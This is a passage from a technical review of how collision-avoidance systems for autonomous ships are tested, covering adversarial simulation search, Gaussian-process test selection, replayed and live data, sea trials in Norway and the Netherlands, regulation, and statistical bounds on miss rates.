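The system under test is deliberately simple. It responds only to the ship it rates most dangerous, always by cutting the throttle to half and turning a fixed angle to starboard. Sitorus and colleagues also tested a version that turns to port.

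| System under test | Training of the adversary | Collisions in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to starboard | On this system | 68 |
| Turns to starboard | 4 million further steps on this system | 70 |
| Turns to port | Only on the starboard version | 19 |
| Either version | 10 million further steps on both versions | 55 |

Both other ships were trying to hit own ship, so the 68 collisions in 100 cases don't measure its chance of colliding in ordinary traffic. The network had also trained on those 100 cases. A useful comparison would be the number of collisions when the other ships choose their waypoints at random.

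Collisions dropped to 19 even though the port version kept the main weakness of responding to one ship at a time. The adversary had learned to exploit starboard turns, so it was poorly suited to testing a version that turns to port. A tester who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that the new version was much safer. The adversary has to be retrained on each new version before a low count is strong evidence of safety.

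A search that finds no collision doesn't prove that an encounter is safe. In one case, own ship was much faster than the other two ships, and two of the three training methods that Sitorus and colleagues compared found no collision. The third found one by steering a ship far across own ship's path and then turning it sharply. In two other cases, none of the three methods found a collision, apparently because neither ship could reach own ship in time.

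Their preferred method gives the network a memory of earlier observations because it observes only part of the simulation's state. Over five training runs, the network with memory caused collisions in 66.8 per cent of cases on average, compared with 65.2 per cent for a similar network without memory. The runs without memory ranged from 58 to 71 per cent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

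The search also doesn't estimate how probable its collisions are. Standard adaptive stress testing, which this method builds on, rewards likely disturbances so that it finds the most likely failure. This method instead penalizes abrupt turns, which is a rough substitute. Someone with experience at sea would still have to judge whether a real crew might sail such a track.

Sitorus and colleagues, citing Torben and colleagues, write that simulation-based testing of autonomous ships needs automatic selection of test cases because there are so many possible encounters. One selection method combines temporal logic with a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model.

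Temporal logic turns a requirement about a whole run into a formula that a program can score. For "always stay at least 450 metres away", the score is the smallest value of the distance minus 450 during the run. In the full-size crossing, the 30-degree turn scores 206 if the obstacle moves at 6 metres per second and 99 if it moves at 5. A negative score means own ship broke the requirement. For a requirement that something happen at least once, such as a clear change of course within a minute, the program takes the largest value instead of the smallest. If own ship must meet two requirements, the program converts both scores to comparable units and takes the lower one.

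A Gaussian process estimates the scores of untested encounters and how uncertain each estimate is. After the runs at 5 and 6 metres per second, the estimates are less certain at lower speeds, and the scores were falling as speed decreased, so the program tries 4 metres per second next. The score is −33, a failure. When a search finds no failure, the program continues until even a cautious estimate, such as the expected score minus three standard deviations, is positive for every encounter in the chosen range.

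The Gaussian process normally assumes that similar encounters have similar scores. This may not hold if the check switches from a starboard turn to a port turn at a certain speed, and the model may miss a narrow range of failures around that speed.

### Recorded and live data

Recorded voyages contain events that a designer may not think to simulate, such as a radar track that splits in two or a crew that ignores the rules. The tester can feed the recorded sensor data to the check and compare its predictions with what happened next.

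However, if the check turns own ship where the original crew held course, the other vessels still follow their recorded tracks. The replay is therefore most reliable up to the first point where the check and the crew disagree. Recordings also contain mostly ordinary manoeuvres, so they offer little evidence about emergency stops.

The check can also run aboard without authority to act, receiving live sensor data and recording what it would do while the crew steers. This tests the real computer and sensors in bad weather, at no risk from the check's decisions. If the check would have turned but the crew holds course and passes at a comfortable distance, the tester can record a possibly needless intervention. The test can't show whether the check's manoeuvre would have worked. A good crew also acts early, so few encounters become dangerous enough to test the check's response.

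Testers can also let the check steer a real vessel among simulated ships. The hull, engine and weather are real, but a collision with a simulated ship does no damage. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* describes such a test, which exposed limits in the collision avoidance function of an existing track control system. If the program receives the simulated ships as ready-made tracks, though, the test can't show whether radar would have detected them.

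### Trials at sea

Researchers tested both scenario-based MPC and the branching-course method on Telemetron, the 8-metre motorboat, as part of a Norwegian research programme. *The Autosea project* (Brekke, Wilthil and colleagues, 2019) reviews that programme.

For scenario-based MPC, Kufoalor and colleagues report three runs in the Trondheimsfjord. Each involved two real vessels, a 14-metre tug and a 12-metre experimental boat, which Telemetron tracked by radar alone:

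- In the run with the split radar track, one vessel approached head-on and the tug crossed from starboard.
- In another run, the vessels approached head-on and from port, and neither gave way. Telemetron made an early turn to starboard and stayed well clear of both.
- In the third run, the vessels crossed from both sides. The tug turned to starboard to take part of the responsibility, while the other vessel held its course. A wrong response to the tug's turn could have brought Telemetron close to it when the tug returned to its original course.

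The two vessels' automatic identification system (AIS) position reports were sometimes inaccurate, especially during manoeuvres, possibly because of delays, so Kufoalor and colleagues didn't treat them as the true positions. This leaves only radar to measure how close the vessels came. The radar settings assume a typical bearing error of 2.3 degrees, which is about 74 metres sideways at one nautical mile and less at shorter range. A future trial could avoid this problem by recording accurate satellite positions on every vessel.

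Telemetron also ran scenario-based MPC in the North Sea, in a challenge that the Dutch research institute Deltares set with the Dutch coastguard, navy and infrastructure ministry. *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance*, published in 2019, describes encounters with vessels that followed the rules and emergencies in which some vessels increased the risk of collision. The method found safe solutions in difficult situations, and in most cases it behaved much as an experienced mariner would expect, though "most" is too vague to give a failure rate. The boat got the other vessels' positions from AIS, so it avoided the hardest part of the radar trials, which was detecting them itself, but it would miss a small boat without a transmitter.

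*Field Demos of Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, from the boat's operator, Maritime Robotics, explains that Telemetron began as a crewed boat and kept its original steering, so a safety driver could be aboard. Kufoalor and colleagues don't mention whether one was present during the fjord runs, or whether anyone took over. This matters because a run could have ended safely only because a person intervened.

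Eriksen and Breivik tested the branching-course method in the Trondheimsfjord on 27 September 2018. Telemetron used clear manoeuvres and successfully avoided one real vessel, which it tracked by radar, and several virtual stationary obstacles at the same time. The virtual obstacles made the trial safer, but they tested only the planning because the program had their exact positions, whereas a real rock might be missing from the chart.

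An earlier trial had already shown the value of going to sea, when it exposed the modified dynamic window's trouble with noisy radar.

*Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries* (Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues, 2023) reports tests from December 2022 of a system that relied only on cameras. The system ran on milliAmpere 2, an eight-camera, 12-passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. In each scenario, the ferry faced a single moving boat. The ferry's path was fixed, and the program searched for a safe sequence of speeds along it rather than comparing rollouts of different courses. The program assumed that the other boat would keep its course and speed. The tracking was accurate in every scenario and the ferry took appropriate action.

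The result may not apply to larger ships. The system estimates distance from where a boat appears in the image, assuming the boat sits at sea level. If a camera is 3 metres above the water, a half-degree error in its tilt can make a boat 50 metres away appear to be at 59 metres, and one 100 metres away at 141. The ferry also ignores anything in areas marked as docks, because moored boats would overload the tracker, so it may not detect a boat leaving its berth until the boat is out in the canal.

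The Dutch project that used MARIN's simulator tested a different collision avoidance system on a larger vessel, the crew boat SeaZip 3. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Collision Avoidance Tested Using Damen Crew Boat* reports that the trials covered 11 scenarios with two other vessels over two days in March 2019, in waters off Den Helder. Trials like these can show that a system works at sea, but they include far too few encounters to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

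### What authorities ask for

IMO is introducing its code for autonomous ships in stages. Arnaoot gives the timetable as it stood in early 2025: a voluntary code that year, a period for gathering experience from 2026 to 2028, and a mandatory code in force from 2032. IMO later rescheduled adoption of the voluntary code for May 2026. Until the mandatory code takes effect, much depends on the country where a ship is registered.

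Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards. According to *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, their approval requires tests on board and sea trials, so simulation alone isn't enough. DNV, one of these societies, publishes a recommended practice for assuring simulation models, DNV-RP-0513.

The European Union has more specific requirements for fully automated road vehicles. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests for approval has to show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what training the users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle and its operating conditions. A ship designer could answer the same questions, although the regulation doesn't apply to ships.

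How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on what it is used to check. One that predicts a ship's ordinary turns to within 20 metres may be good enough for course changes in open water but useless for testing an emergency stop in a harbour.

### An acceptance list

Before the check gets authority over the ship, the designer should be able to confirm the following:

1. The tester chose the encounters and the pass limits before seeing any results, and nobody used those encounters for tuning.
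2. The encounters include crews that break the rules, lost radar tracks and late position reports.
3. An independent simulator leads to the same decisions, or the designer can explain the differences.
4. The safety margin covers the largest recorded prediction errors for every type of manoeuvre, including stopping.
5. The slowest decision in the busiest expected traffic leaves enough time for the backup action.
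6. The check prevents far more collisions than it causes, and the designer has examined every one it causes.
7. Needless interventions are rare enough that the crew will leave the check switched on.
8. An adversarial search trained on the current version has found no failure that the designer can't explain or correct.
9. The backup action has worked on the real ship, including after a sensor failure and a computer crash.
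10. The tester has counted every takeover by a safety driver as a failure, unless a review showed it was unnecessary.

The designer also has to decide how many encounters are enough. If no hazard is missed in n independent encounters, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of missed hazards per encounter is e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This comes from setting (1 − e)ⁿ to 5 per cent, by the same reasoning as the sampling formula.

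| Encounters without a missed hazard | 95% upper bound per encounter |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 400 encounters without a miss, the tester can rule out a miss rate above about 0.75 per cent. At that rate, the check would still miss seven or eight hazards a year on a ship with 1,000 annual encounters. One miss among the 400 would raise the upper bound to about 1.2 per cent.

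The encounters must also be independent and resemble those the ship will meet in service. If the 400 encounters come from 40 voyages, and conditions barely change during each voyage, they may provide little more evidence than 40 independent tests. The bound would then be about 7 per cent.

Many encounters also don't test the check, because the agent never considers an unsafe action. If it considered one in only 20 of the 400 encounters, the check was tested 20 times. Even if it caught all 20, it could still miss up to 14 per cent of unsafe actions. On a quiet route, the rate per encounter can therefore look reassuring even when there is little evidence that the check works.

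The result applies only to the version tested. If the designer later changes the ship model, the sensors or the weights in the hazard score, the old encounters count towards the 400 only if a replay shows that the new version would have made the same decisions.
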